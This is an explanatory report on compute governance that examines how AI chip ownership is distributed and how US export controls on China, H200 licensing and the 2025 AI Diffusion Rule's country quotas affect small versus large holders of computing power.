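# How compute governance rules lead to unequal access to computing power

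## Who holds AI computing power, and what it means for a rule to treat holders alike

Compute governance is the use of computing power, or "compute", to control artificial intelligence. Governments write rules for the specialised chips that train and run AI systems, and for the data centres that house those chips. These rules include export licences, reporting duties, limits on size, and programmes that hand out computing time. A holder is the company or public body that owns the chips.

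A rule can set the same conditions for every holder of computing power and still leave small holders worse off than large ones, for instance because a small company has no compliance staff. It is hard to establish how often this happens and how severe it is, because an unequal distribution after a rule takes effect has at least three possible origins. The inequality may have existed before the rule, the rule may have produced it while setting the same conditions for everyone, or the government may have openly favoured some holders. To tell these apart, one needs to know how much computing power each holder had before the rule, which unit it is measured in, and what "the same conditions" means.

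### Chips, speeds and totals

AI chips differ so much in speed that counting them is of limited use, so analysts convert them into a common unit, usually the H100-equivalent (H100e), named after Nvidia's H100 data-centre chip. Most figures on chip ownership come from estimates by Epoch AI, a research organisation. Epoch divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. 8-bit arithmetic is coarse but precise enough for AI work. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100e.

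US export rules use a different measure, total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the bit length of those operations. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) lists the H100's rated speed as 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832.

Both of these are speeds, whereas training compute is the total number of operations (FLOP) used to train a model, however long that takes. At the H100's rated speed, which real training runs do not reach, 10,000 chips would need about 58 days to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations, a threshold some regulators use. A million chips would need about 14 hours. A rule that counts operations can therefore cover developers who train for a long time on a modest cluster, whom a rule that counts chips would miss.

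The choice of unit can also change a holder's share considerably. China had about 18% of the world's AI chips by number but only about 10% by computing power, because Chinese companies rely more heavily on slower chips, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), which reports Epoch's customs-based estimates. The H100-equivalent (H100e) measures only calculation speed, but running an AI agent over long documents also depends on memory and on how fast chips exchange data. Epoch has built a second index for that kind of work. Nvidia's recent Blackwell chips provided about 73% of world capacity in mid-2026 on the new index, compared with 50% on peak speed (*Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, 2026). H100e therefore understates the capacity for such work of a company that bought late and owns mostly Blackwells. The new index has problems too, since a top Blackwell system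 tested on one large model delivered only about half the throughput that Epoch had calculated.

### What governments do with compute

Governments can do three things with compute, in the scheme of Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*. They can track it, in order to see who is building what. They can subsidise or limit access to it, and so shift capability from some projects to others. And they can use control over the hardware to enforce further conditions. (The post summarises a paper by nineteen people, several of them at OpenAI, and its authors concede that readers have reason to be suspicious of that.)

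Tracking might mean requiring cloud companies, which rent out computing power, to identify their large customers. Allocation includes grants of computing time to academics, start-ups or poorer countries. The enforcement proposals are more speculative. One is a chip that can connect at high speed to only a few others, so that nobody could combine thousands of them into a single training cluster. No such chip existed when the paper was written. Another is a cryptographic lock that would prevent risky training runs from starting unless several parties jointly approved them.

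The case for governing AI through compute, rather than through data or algorithms, is that compute is physical. Training an advanced system takes tens of thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, which are hard for a developer to hide. Chips are easy to count, very few companies make them, and a government can withhold them, which it cannot do with ideas.

Allocation is meant to change who has compute. Tracking doesn't move any chips, but it requires record-keeping, and reporting on 5,000 chips takes more than a thousandth of the work of reporting on five million, so smaller holders do more work per chip. Enforcement may or may not burden them more, depending on whether the condition costs money per chip or per company. Heim and colleagues see part of this danger. They recommend excluding small-scale compute from such regimes, and they warn that central control over compute invites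 abuse by governments and companies, including regulatory capture. But they also count a concentrated supply chain, including data centres, among the things that make compute governable, which gives a regulator who wants easy supervision some reason to be content with few holders.

### Five companies, 71%

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute in the fourth quarter of 2025, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024. The industry calls companies of this size hyperscalers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google alone at around 5 million H100 equivalents (H100e), a quarter of the world total, with almost 4 million of that in TPUs, the chips it designs itself. Chinese companies together owned just over 5% of the total. No rule limited what the five hyperscalers could buy in the United States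 during those two years, so the rise in their share must have other causes.

Companies rarely disclose how many chips they own, so Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates ownership from sales. It starts from Nvidia's statements that its four or five largest customers provide about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch divides that half among the companies using financial analysts' estimates, then checks the result against each company's capital spending. Epoch raised Meta's share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue from 11% to about 13%, because a constant 11% would have meant that Meta spent a shrinking portion of its budget on the chips in 2025, during a building boom. By this method, the five companies hold around 60% of all Nvidia compute. Their own chips raise the total further, since Epoch counts every TPU as Google's and every Trainium chip as Amazon's.

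Hyperscalers reportedly pay 5 to 10% less for Nvidia servers than "neoclouds", the smaller cloud companies that specialise in AI. A neocloud with the same budget therefore gets 5 to 10% fewer chips, even without any government rules on compute.

The estimate is less precise than a figure like 71% suggests. Epoch AI applies no strict legal test of ownership, and it credits some jointly owned data centres to the technology company involved. It counts chips once the manufacturer books the sale, which can be months before anyone switches them on. A more serious gap for questions of access is that the least is known about small holders, whom a badly designed rule would hurt first. Roughly a quarter of Nvidia compute belongs to "other" owners outside the named groups, including dozens of neoclouds, and Epoch AI knows of no comprehensive breakdown.

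Smuggling makes China's share more uncertain. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. Adding the median would raise the Chinese share from just over 5% to 8 or 9%. The five hyperscalers' share is also uncertain, since another edition of Epoch AI's estimate put it at about two-thirds, up from about 60%. The level seems uncertain by several points, while the rise of seven or eight points seems firmer because it appears in both editions.

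At the end of November 2026, Epoch's ownership series still stopped at the fourth quarter of 2025. That gap matters because the computing power sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Later evidence is mixed on whether the five companies' share has risen or fallen. Their capital spending reached $230 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 118% more than a year earlier, according to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026). But Nvidia said that customers other than hyperscalers led its growth in the quarter to January 2026, and Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, planned to start selling them to outside buyers such as the AI developer Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* records that Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100e, so the five companies' current share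 depends heavily on who received those chips.

Two other percentages measure different things from the 71% figure and do not update it. The first, 72%, is Epoch's figure for the share of AI compute that has ended up in the United States since 2022. It counts chips by location, regardless of owner, and its closeness to 71% is a coincidence. The other, 48%, is the hyperscalers' share of worldwide data-centre capacity at the end of 2025, which Computer Weekly's *Hyperscaler datacentres set to dominate by 2031* takes from Synergy Research Group. The worldwide total includes ordinary corporate computing, and the hyperscalers lease about 40% of their capacity.

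### Owning, renting and using

When a laboratory rents chips, Epoch AI counts them under the cloud company that owns them. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, so most of it is counted under other companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates use separately, covering research, training and running finished models.

| Laboratory | Compute used, December 2025 (H100e, median) | 90% range | Main owners of the chips |
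|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Itself |

Some rows are more reliable than others. OpenAI disclosed the electrical capacity of its data centres, 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI converted this into chips. A second calculation, based on OpenAI's reported cloud bill, gave a similar result of 1.64 million H100e. The Anthropic figure relies on a memo to investors in which OpenAI, a competitor, estimated Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. For DeepMind and Meta, it is hard to separate the laboratory's chips from those the parent company needs for advertising and, in Google's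 case, for cloud customers.

The medians add up to about 6.1 million H100e. The five laboratories' share of the world's compute depends on how many chips were running. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, but Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million were in operation if installation takes one quarter, and 12 million if it takes two. The laboratories would then account for 38% in the first case and about half in the second. The essay itself, using earlier figures that it describes as tentative, concludes that they probably used less than half.

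Comparing this with the 71% does not show that use is less concentrated than ownership, because the five laboratories are not the five largest users. Google's and Meta's recommendation systems use enormous amounts of compute, and Epoch has no good estimate of how much Microsoft and Amazon use for their own models.

A rule on owners and a rule on users reach different companies. For example, a reporting duty could have started at 500,000 H100e at the end of 2025. If it applied to owners, it would have covered the five hyperscalers, CoreWeave (the largest neocloud, with roughly 850,000) and xAI. It would have covered OpenAI and Anthropic only if it applied to users. Companies' roles also change. In 2026 xAI agreed to rent its whole Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100e, to Anthropic.

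Renting computing power gives weaker access than owning it, because the renter depends on a contract and on the market price. The hourly price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026. If a law places a duty only on owners, they can still pass the cost of complying on to renters through higher prices.

### Flat rules, threshold rules and status rules

A flat rule sets the same conditions for every holder, such as requiring all owners of AI chips to register them. A threshold rule also sets the same conditions for everyone, but ties them to a stated size, so that only owners of more than 100,000 H100e must register, for example. A status rule sets conditions based on who the holder is, such as where it has its headquarters or whether a government has approved it beforehand. For example, under the American "validated end user" arrangement, buyers whom the US government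 has vetted can receive controlled chips without a licence for each shipment.

Only flat rules and threshold rules are uniform, meaning that their text names no favoured class. There may be good reasons for a status rule, such as national security. But if approved companies gain an advantage under it, that is because the government chose them.

A rule can be worded the same for every holder and still affect them very differently. Suppose registration costs every holder $5 million a year. Google, with about 5 million H100e, would pay $1 a year per H100e. A company with 5,000 H100s would pay $1,000 a year per chip, on hardware that costs perhaps $30,000 to $40,000 apiece. Economists call this a fixed compliance cost, and it falls hardest on the smallest holder even if nobody intended that.

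A threshold spares the smallest holders, which is why Heim and colleagues favour leaving them out. But holders just above the threshold pay the full cost of compliance with the least compute to spread it over, and companies just below it have a reason to stay there. Where to set the threshold is also a political choice. At the end of 2025, a threshold of 4.5 million H100e would probably have covered only Google. Such a rule would still be uniform by the definition above, even though its drafters would have known which company it targeted. As chips get faster and fleets grow, a threshold meant for the largest companies will also cover ordinary ones unless someone raises it.

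Actual laws mix these types. One clause may set a size threshold and the next may exempt approved buyers, so each clause needs its own classification.

### Measuring what happens when a small holder leaves

If five holders have 40, 25, 15, 12 and 8% of all compute, the simplest measure of concentration, the top-five share, is 100%. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) is the sum of the squared percentage shares: 1,600 + 625 + 225 + 144 + 64 = 2,658. A single holder would score 10,000. The Gini coefficient measures how unequal the holders' shares are, from 0 when all are equal to nearly 1 when one of very many holders has everything. It is the sum of the gaps between every pair of holders (154 points across ten pairs) divided by the number of holders times the total share: 154 / (5 × 100) ≈ 0.31.

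If a flat fee drives out the smallest holder and the other four absorb its 8% share in proportion to their size, their shares rise to about 43.5, 27.2, 16.3 and 13.0%.

| Measure | Before | After, four survivors only | After, departed holder counted as zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-five share | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| HHI | 2,658 | 3,065 | 3,065 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.40 |

The top-five share has not changed, because in a market with only five holders it is always 100%. In a larger market it can change, but it doesn't measure how computing power is divided among the top five. Epoch's 71% would be the same whether the five hyperscalers were equal in size or one was much larger than the others.

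The HHI has risen, and the size of the rise depends on who took the abandoned share. If the largest holder had taken all 8 points, the index would have reached 3,298; if the 12% holder had taken them, it would have reached only 2,850. Epoch's figures give a rough floor for the real market. With Google at 25%, Meta at about 10% and the remaining 36 points split evenly among Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, the five contribute about 1,160, and any less even split gives more. The index is poor at detecting losses among the smallest holders. If ten holders with 0.1% each gave up their chips and the rest absorbed them in proportion, the HHI would rise by about 2%, which is well within the error of the estimates, even though ten organisations had lost their hardware.

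The Gini coefficient can mislead when a holder drops out. It fell from 0.31 to 0.26 after one of the five holders went under, because the remaining four have more similar amounts of computing power than the original five did. Counting the departed holder as zero gives 0.40, which better reflects the change in access. But there is no clear place to stop, since one could also count every company that might have bought chips and did not, which would push the figure towards 1. The sensible course is to fix the list of holders before the rule takes effect and keep everyone on it afterwards.

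All three measures also depend on counting owners rather than users. If the company that gave up its 8% then rents the same capacity from the largest holder, it no longer controls that capacity but can still use it, and none of the numbers in the table changes.

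## US chip performance thresholds and the companies of China, 2022 to 2026

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of its fastest AI chips to China. Whether a sale needs a licence depends on the chip's speed and destination, not the buyer's size, so ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, faced the same limit as a university laboratory that wanted one server. This is a status rule between countries, because it singles out China, but a flat rule among ordinary Chinese buyers. A separate blacklist, the Entity List, imposes stricter terms on named organisations such as developers of military supercomputers.

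### How the limit defines a restricted chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, issued *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* in 2022. The rule covered a chip only if it had a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. A chip could reach a TPP of 4,800 with 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or with 300 trillion 16-bit ones. Nvidia's H100 had a TPP of 15,832, more than three times the threshold. An exporter needed a licence to send a covered chip to China, however small the order, and the bureau reviewed most applications with a presumption of denial.

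Within a year the Bureau of Industry and Security had learned that some chips outside this definition could train AI models nearly as well as those within it. Its revised rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), dropped the condition on data exchange (National Law Review, 2023) and added a measure called performance density, which is a chip's TPP divided by its area in square millimetres. Without this measure, a buyer could have combined many small chips, each below the speed limit, to match the restricted ones.

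The 2023 rule has a strict tier and a milder one for data-centre chips. The strict tier covers chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. The bureau presumes denial for exports of these chips to China. The milder tier covers chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 but below 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6 but below 5.92, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2 but below 5.92. To export these chips, the exporter notifies the bureau, which has 25 days to object.

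A chip with a TPP of 2,400 on 400 square millimetres of silicon has a density of 6, which puts it in the strict tier. On 800 square millimetres, its density is 3, which puts it in the milder tier. If its maker then lowers the TPP to 2,390, the chip falls outside both tiers.

The bureau justified the milder tier by warning that a "sufficiently well-resourced actor" could still train large AI systems on such chips. Its officials recognised that a company with enough money can make up for slower chips by buying more of them. A speed limit therefore hurts a company that can buy and power ten thousand slow chips less than one that can afford only fifty.

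### Chips built to stay under the limit

Nvidia responded to each limit with a chip that fell just below it. The A800 and H800 matched the AI calculating speed of the A100 and H100 but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes per second, which put them outside the 2022 definition. The 2023 rule covered both. Nvidia then designed the H20 for China, with a TPP of about 2,370 on a large piece of silicon. In April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence for the H20 too, and Nvidia took a $5.5 billion charge, according to RTTNews' *Nvidia Resumes H200 Chip Production For China After Receiving Purchase Orders* (2026). The government cleared the H20 again that summer.

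A slower chip is still useful, but its buyer needs more of them. Nvidia's H200 is almost six times as powerful as the H20, according to Business Day's *Alibaba and ByteDance move to secure Nvidia’s H200 chips* (2025). Replacing one H200 therefore takes about six H20s, plus the space, electricity and networking to run them. Large internet companies already have data centres, and engineers who can spread work over more chips. A university department may have neither. (This is an inference from the hardware, and actual buyers may have coped better or worse.)

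By October 2026, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX PRO 5500 cards at about $11,400 each, according to The Indian Express' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders*. Total Chinese orders exceeded 6 million. Tansun Technology, a Shenzhen-listed financial-technology and computing company, had agreed to buy 20,000. The card is a workstation product that complies with the US limits, and buyers want it mainly for running trained models.

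Nvidia warned that it might deliver only 5 to 10% of what buyers had requested. If it cut every order by the same proportion, the three internet companies would receive at least 150,000 to 300,000 cards and Tansun 1,000 to 2,000. A proportional cut would give the most cards to whoever ordered the most, so buyers that expect rationing have good reason to order more than they need. Few small companies can credibly order a billion dollars' worth of cards. These figures are based on orders, and commercial deliveries should not begin until the first quarter of 2027.

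### Old stock and foreign data centres

Owners kept the chips that had reached China before a limit took effect, and the 2022 rule let suppliers go on repairing them and updating their software. This grandfathering favoured companies that had bought early and in bulk. Nvidia could sell the A800 to China without a licence until 23 October 2023, so companies that had money and took the first limit as a warning had about a year to build up stock, which a start-up founded in 2024 could not do.

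When companies asked for longer notice of new rules, the US Bureau of Industry and Security replied that a six-month delay in 2022 would have let Chinese buyers stockpile manufacturing equipment and supercomputer parts. The bureau gave two weeks' notice of the 2022 chip limit. The 2023 rule allowed about a month, but according to a securities filing by Nvidia, the US government ended that period early on 23 October and immediately required licences for Nvidia's fastest data-centre chips, including the A800. The bureau did not name any companies that stockpiled or give quantities, so its account does not show how large any company's reserve was.

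The permission to repair did not cover supercomputers in China, which the Bureau of Industry and Security defined as systems capable of 100 quadrillion double-precision calculations per second, or 200 quadrillion single-precision ones, within 41,600 cubic feet. This exclusion affected large owners more, because a large AI cluster can exceed that threshold, while a laboratory's single server falls far below it.

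In 2023 the bureau cited reports that some Chinese companies were also buying restricted chips through foreign subsidiaries and running data centres outside China. It extended the licence requirement to companies anywhere in the world whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China. This covered purchases but left companies largely free to rent chips from foreign owners. The US government did not move to limit such renting until November 2026.

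Renting takes less capital than buying, so in principle it could have helped start-ups most, but a company the size of ByteDance can commission an entire data centre from a foreign operator on a long contract. The bureau gave no names or amounts for renting either, and it remains unclear whether renting helped start-ups or large companies more.

### Approved customers for the H200

On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China in exchange for a 25% fee for the US government (JD Supra). The H200 calculates as fast as the H100 and has larger, faster memory. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, argued in a 2026 Bureau of Industry and Security press release that controlled sales would strengthen the American technology ecosystem.

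The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the policy into effect on 15 January. For chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, it replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review. Several conditions apply:

- The total TPP of a product sent to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of what the exporter has shipped to customers in the United States since the product's launch.
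- An independent laboratory in the United States must test every shipment before export, though it may test a sample of each batch.
- Exports may not delay orders from American customers.
- The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers, and the exporter must describe the physical security of the site.

The volume cap applies to China and Macau as a whole, with no share reserved for small buyers. If orders ever reach the cap, the companies that ordered first will have used it up.

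A presidential proclamation of 14 January, not this rule, imposed the 25% payment as an import duty, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). The duty applies to sales to China because TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan and the chips must enter the United States for testing before going on to China. Shipments directly from Taiwan to China still face a presumption of denial.

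The January rule set the same conditions for all ordinary Chinese companies and named no approved buyers, but officials chose the buyers licence by licence, so it operated as a status rule. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved ten companies to buy up to 75,000 chips each, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. The six it names are Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance, JD.com, Lenovo and Foxconn. None is a start-up or a university, though Lenovo and Foxconn build servers for others and might have passed some chips on. The bureau had expected about 100 additional licence applications a year, so it is unlikely to have planned for thousands of small buyers.

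A small company may find it hard to rent H200s from an approved cloud company, because the exporter must give the bureau a list of the intended remote users in China. A start-up that first needs chips in June is unlikely to be on a list compiled in January. The cloud company must also promise not to transfer a model trained on the chips to any user not disclosed in the licence application, unless the bureau authorises it.

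### Beijing's own limits

US approval brought few chips into China, because Beijing restricted purchases too. In September 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China instructed ByteDance, Alibaba and others to cancel their orders for the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia card built for the Chinese market, according to The Decoder's *China orders Bytedance and Alibaba to cancel Nvidia AI chip purchases*. The Chinese government also barred state-funded data centres from buying Nvidia's AI chips.

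Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* describes how, after Trump's announcement, officials asked Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent how many H200s they would want and for what. One proposal would have required buyers to purchase a set ratio of domestic chips with each H200 order, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025). A company that already buys Huawei chips in bulk could easily meet this condition, but a laboratory that needs eight H200s and has software written for Nvidia hardware would have to pay for domestic chips it may not be able to use.

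In July 2026, according to The Information, Chinese officials told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could obtain limited quantities of H200s for training. The total might be fewer than 200,000 chips. DeepSeek is much smaller than the other two companies, so approval did not depend on size alone. Kessler called the shipments up to that point minimal, which is consistent with the press reports, which recorded no deliveries in May.

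ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s by August, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reports that in November several large internet companies each had about that many, while about 600,000 more were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's approval. At the H200's rated speed, the chips in Hong Kong have more than half as much computing power as all the AI chips Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025 by Epoch AI's count, excluding smuggled chips.

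The 600,000 figure comes from two anonymous sources and is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation data-centre chips to China in the quarter to 25 October, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). At $30,000 a chip, that is 80,000 chips. Nvidia may have recorded the other sales in a different quarter or not yet made them, or the estimate may be too high.

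On 17 November Nvidia announced, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping these chips to China, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. As of late November 2026, US policy still allows case-by-case licences, but Nvidia has stopped using its licences and Beijing has not approved large imports.

### What different buyers obtained

Universities appear in the record mainly as grey-market buyers. Business Day reports that Reuters reviewed more than 100 tenders and academic papers and found that elite universities, data-centre companies and organisations with military ties had sought H200s through unofficial channels before the US allowed any sales. The only university purchase with a stated quantity was for two H200 cards, listed in a procurement result of 21 October 2026 at 437,350 yuan (about $65,000) each, according to EconoTimes'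 *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026).

| Buyer | Chips | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | about 10,000 H200s | Received by August 2026 |
| Tencent | about 10,000 H200s | Received by August 2026 |
| ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent together | over 3 million RTX PRO 5500s | Ordered; Nvidia may fill 5–10% |
| Tansun Technology | 20,000 RTX PRO 5500s | Agreed to buy; delivery uncertain |
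| One university | 2 H200s | Listed in a procurement result |

The contrast between 10,000 chips and two is less informative than it looks, because one tender is not a university's whole stock and internet companies need far more computing power than universities under any rules. Price is perhaps a better guide to the restrictions' effect. By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier, according to CNA. At that price, a laboratory with a fixed budget could buy about a third as many servers as it could a year earlier. ByteDance and Tencent could buy at least their 10,000 chips through the licensed channel, at Nvidia's price plus whatever part of the duty Nvidia passed on. The 6 million yuan was only an asking price, though, and does not confirm a sale, according to EconoTimes.

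There is even less evidence about AI start-ups, because the Reuters figures include no quantities for them, and start-ups that rent computing power from Alibaba or Tencent would not be counted as buyers. It is also unclear who received the domestic chips. Huawei has gained market share, but Chinese manufacturers struggle to match American products, partly because other US controls restrict their access to manufacturing equipment. Bulk orders probably get priority when domestic chips are scarce.

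### Whether exclusion was the purpose

A defender of the controls could reply that exclusion is their purpose. The US government restricts these chips to keep China from using them for military AI, so if a Chinese laboratory has to do without them, the policy is working. I think this reply is substantially correct about the gap between countries. The 2022 rule targeted China, so no theory of fixed compliance costs is needed to explain why American companies have more chips than Chinese ones.

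The aim of denying chips to China concerns the country's total supply, so it does not explain why the chips that still get through should go to ByteDance and Tencent and hardly at all to universities. If anything, this outcome works against that aim, because a limit that is hardest on small buyers mostly removes the computing power that worried Washington least. A company with 10,000 H200s can use them all in one large training run, while a thousand laboratories with ten chips each could not easily combine theirs.

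There may still be a security case for concentration. It is much easier for US officials to check how ten large companies screen their customers than to check how a thousand laboratories do, and this might be why the licences went to well-known companies. That would be a reason to favour some holders openly, and officials would have to justify doing so separately.

It is harder to say how much of the inequality inside China the US rules caused. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent would have bought a large part of China's chips in a free market too, and the evidence here includes no breakdown of Chinese holdings before October 2022. Between 2022 and 2025, the uniform limit probably widened the existing gap by favouring companies that had old stock and could afford the extra cost of working with slower chips. In 2026, by contrast, both governments chose which companies could receive H200 deliveries.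 If the Hong Kong figure is roughly right, Beijing's refusal did more than the American licence conditions to limit those deliveries to about 10,000 chips per company.

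## The 2025 AI Diffusion Rule and its country caps

The export rules for China limited the speed of chips Chinese companies could buy. In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the US government added limits on quantity for most of the rest of the world. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, gave each country in a large middle group the same quota of computing power. It also offered approved companies a much larger allowance outside that quota.

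The government never enforced the quotas. The Trump administration announced in May 2025, just before companies had to comply, that it would rescind the rule, and the bureau formally removed it in November 2026. Claims about who would have gained or lost under it are therefore predictions based on its text.

### Three groups of countries

The rule required a licence to export chips in the strict tier of the 2023 rule, such as the H100, to any country. How easily a buyer could get a licence, or avoid needing one, depended on its location and on where its parent company had its headquarters.

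Buyers headquartered in the United States and 18 partners, including Japan, Germany, the United Kingdom and Taiwan, needed no licence for chips they installed within that group. They signed a one-time certificate promising, among other things, not to pass the chips to outsiders. China, Russia, Iran and other countries under US arms embargoes, together with Macau, still faced a presumption of denial. All other countries, including India, Brazil, Poland and Switzerland, formed the middle group.

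The bureau chose the countries in the top group because they had safeguards against chip diversion and industries likely to use AI in the common interest of the United States and its allies. Only 10 of the 27 EU members qualified. A Spanish cloud company could have bought 60,000 H100s after signing a certificate. A Portuguese competitor would have needed a licence even for a data centre in Spain, and it could not have bought 60,000 for use in Portugal without special approval.

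### One quota per country

Each country in the middle group could receive chips with a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 790 million between 2025 and 2027. At 15,832 per H100, that is about 49,900 H100s. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 35 times as much computing power in December 2025. The bureau would presume approval of licence applications until a country reached its quota and deny them afterwards. A government that gave the United States suitable security assurances could have its quota raised by up to 100%.

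The quota was the same for every country, whatever its population. It came to about one H100 for every eight people in Iceland, and one for nearly 30,000 people in India.

How the bureau counted chips also mattered to buyers:

- It added up the computing power it had licensed, not the chips that had arrived. Licences generally lasted a year, so an order could take up part of the quota months before delivery.
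- The total was cumulative for all three years. (The bureau's introduction to the rule mentions totals "in a given calendar year" at one point, but the regulation itself sets a single running total.)
- Chips exported before 2025 did not count, so companies that had bought early kept their stock and could still compete for the quota.
- Chips that a holder lost, broke, resold or moved abroad dropped out of the count.

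All unapproved buyers in a country competed for this one quota. The rule reserved no part of it for small companies and set no limit on how much one buyer could take. If a telecoms company had obtained a licence for 40,000 H100s in mid-2025, the other unapproved buyers would have had about 9,900 to share until the end of 2027.

An applicant also had to show a purchase order or an equivalent firm contract. This would have stopped companies from claiming quota for projects that might never happen, but it favoured buyers who already had money and a supplier. A start-up still raising funds in 2026 might have found no quota left by the time it could apply. The bureau planned to publish how much of its quota each country had used, which might have helped small buyers to plan, but large buyers could also have used the figures to apply before the quota ran out.

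Foreign companies could compete with local ones for a country's quota. In its *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, the bureau explained that chips licensed to a company without approved status would count against the host country. An American cloud company that built a data centre in Chile without such status would have drawn on Chile's quota.

### Orders of up to 1,700 chips

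A licence exception let any buyer outside the embargoed group receive up to 26.9 million TPP each calendar year, or about 1,700 H100s. These chips needed no licence, so they did not count against the country's quota. The buyer had to certify that it was within the limit, and the exporter had to send that certificate to the bureau within 30 days of shipment.

A buyer could get its 1,700 chips from several exporters, but the exception covered only direct purchases, not sales through distributors or transfers between companies within a country. The limit applied to the ultimate parent company, so a group could not raise it by creating subsidiaries.

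Only owners from the top group could choose to count chips against the limit of another organisation that would operate them. An American owner could therefore have supplied several local operators, each with its own annual limit, while a Brazilian owner had only one limit.

### What approved companies could buy

The rule divided the existing validated end user scheme in two. A company with national status could run data centres in one named country and needed a separate approval for each further country. Universal status was open only to companies headquartered in top-group countries, and one approval covered data centres in every country outside the embargoed group.

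A company with national status could own 633 million TPP, or about 40,000 H100s, in the first quarter of 2025. The allowance rose every quarter, reaching 5,064 million TPP, or about 320,000 H100s, in 2027. These limits were cumulative, so a company that had used its full allowance in early 2025 could have added only about 20,000 H100s in the next quarter. The bureau set the allowance about one year behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to need. Several companies could hold national status in the same country, each with its own allowance, and none of their chips counted against the country's quota.

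A company with universal status could keep no more than 25% of its own computing power outside the top group of countries, and no more than 7% in any one country outside that group. American companies with this status also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States.

Every company with universal status faced the same percentage caps, so the largest companies could place far more computing power in middle-group countries. Google, with about 5 million H100e, could have placed 7% of its total, or 350,000, in a single middle-group country, which is seven times that country's whole quota. CoreWeave, with roughly 850,000, could have placed about 60,000. For a cloud company with 20,000, the same cap would have been 1,400, less than the small-order exception allowed in one year. A company of that size could have applied for national status instead, one country at a time.

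### The cost of qualifying

An approved company had to run its data centres to a standard close to that of the US government's own. The main conditions were:

- a yearly certificate from an accredited assessor that the site met FedRAMP High, the US government's strictest security level for unclassified cloud services
- no windows in the rooms that hold the servers, and either a guard patrol at all hours or an alarm system with a 15-minute response
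- background checks on everyone who could enter unescorted, and a programme to detect threats from insiders
- no reliance on advanced chips or network equipment from companies in China or other embargoed countries
- a count of all its chips every six months, with records kept for five years

Applicants for national status also had to list their current and potential customers.

Most of these compliance costs are fixed per site. A guard patrol, for example, costs about the same for 5,000 chips as for 50,000. The bureau published no estimate of these costs, but it did estimate the paperwork at about 800 additional submissions and roughly half an hour per licence application. It did not prepare an analysis of the rule's effect on small organisations. The law did not require one because the bureau issued the rule without first proposing it for comment.

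Companies could not meet every condition by spending money. Under one clause, a middle-group company could qualify only if its government had an arrangement with the United States. Another clause was looser, providing only that the two governments "may" negotiate assurances first. If either government ended the arrangement, the company could lose its status even if it had broken no rules.

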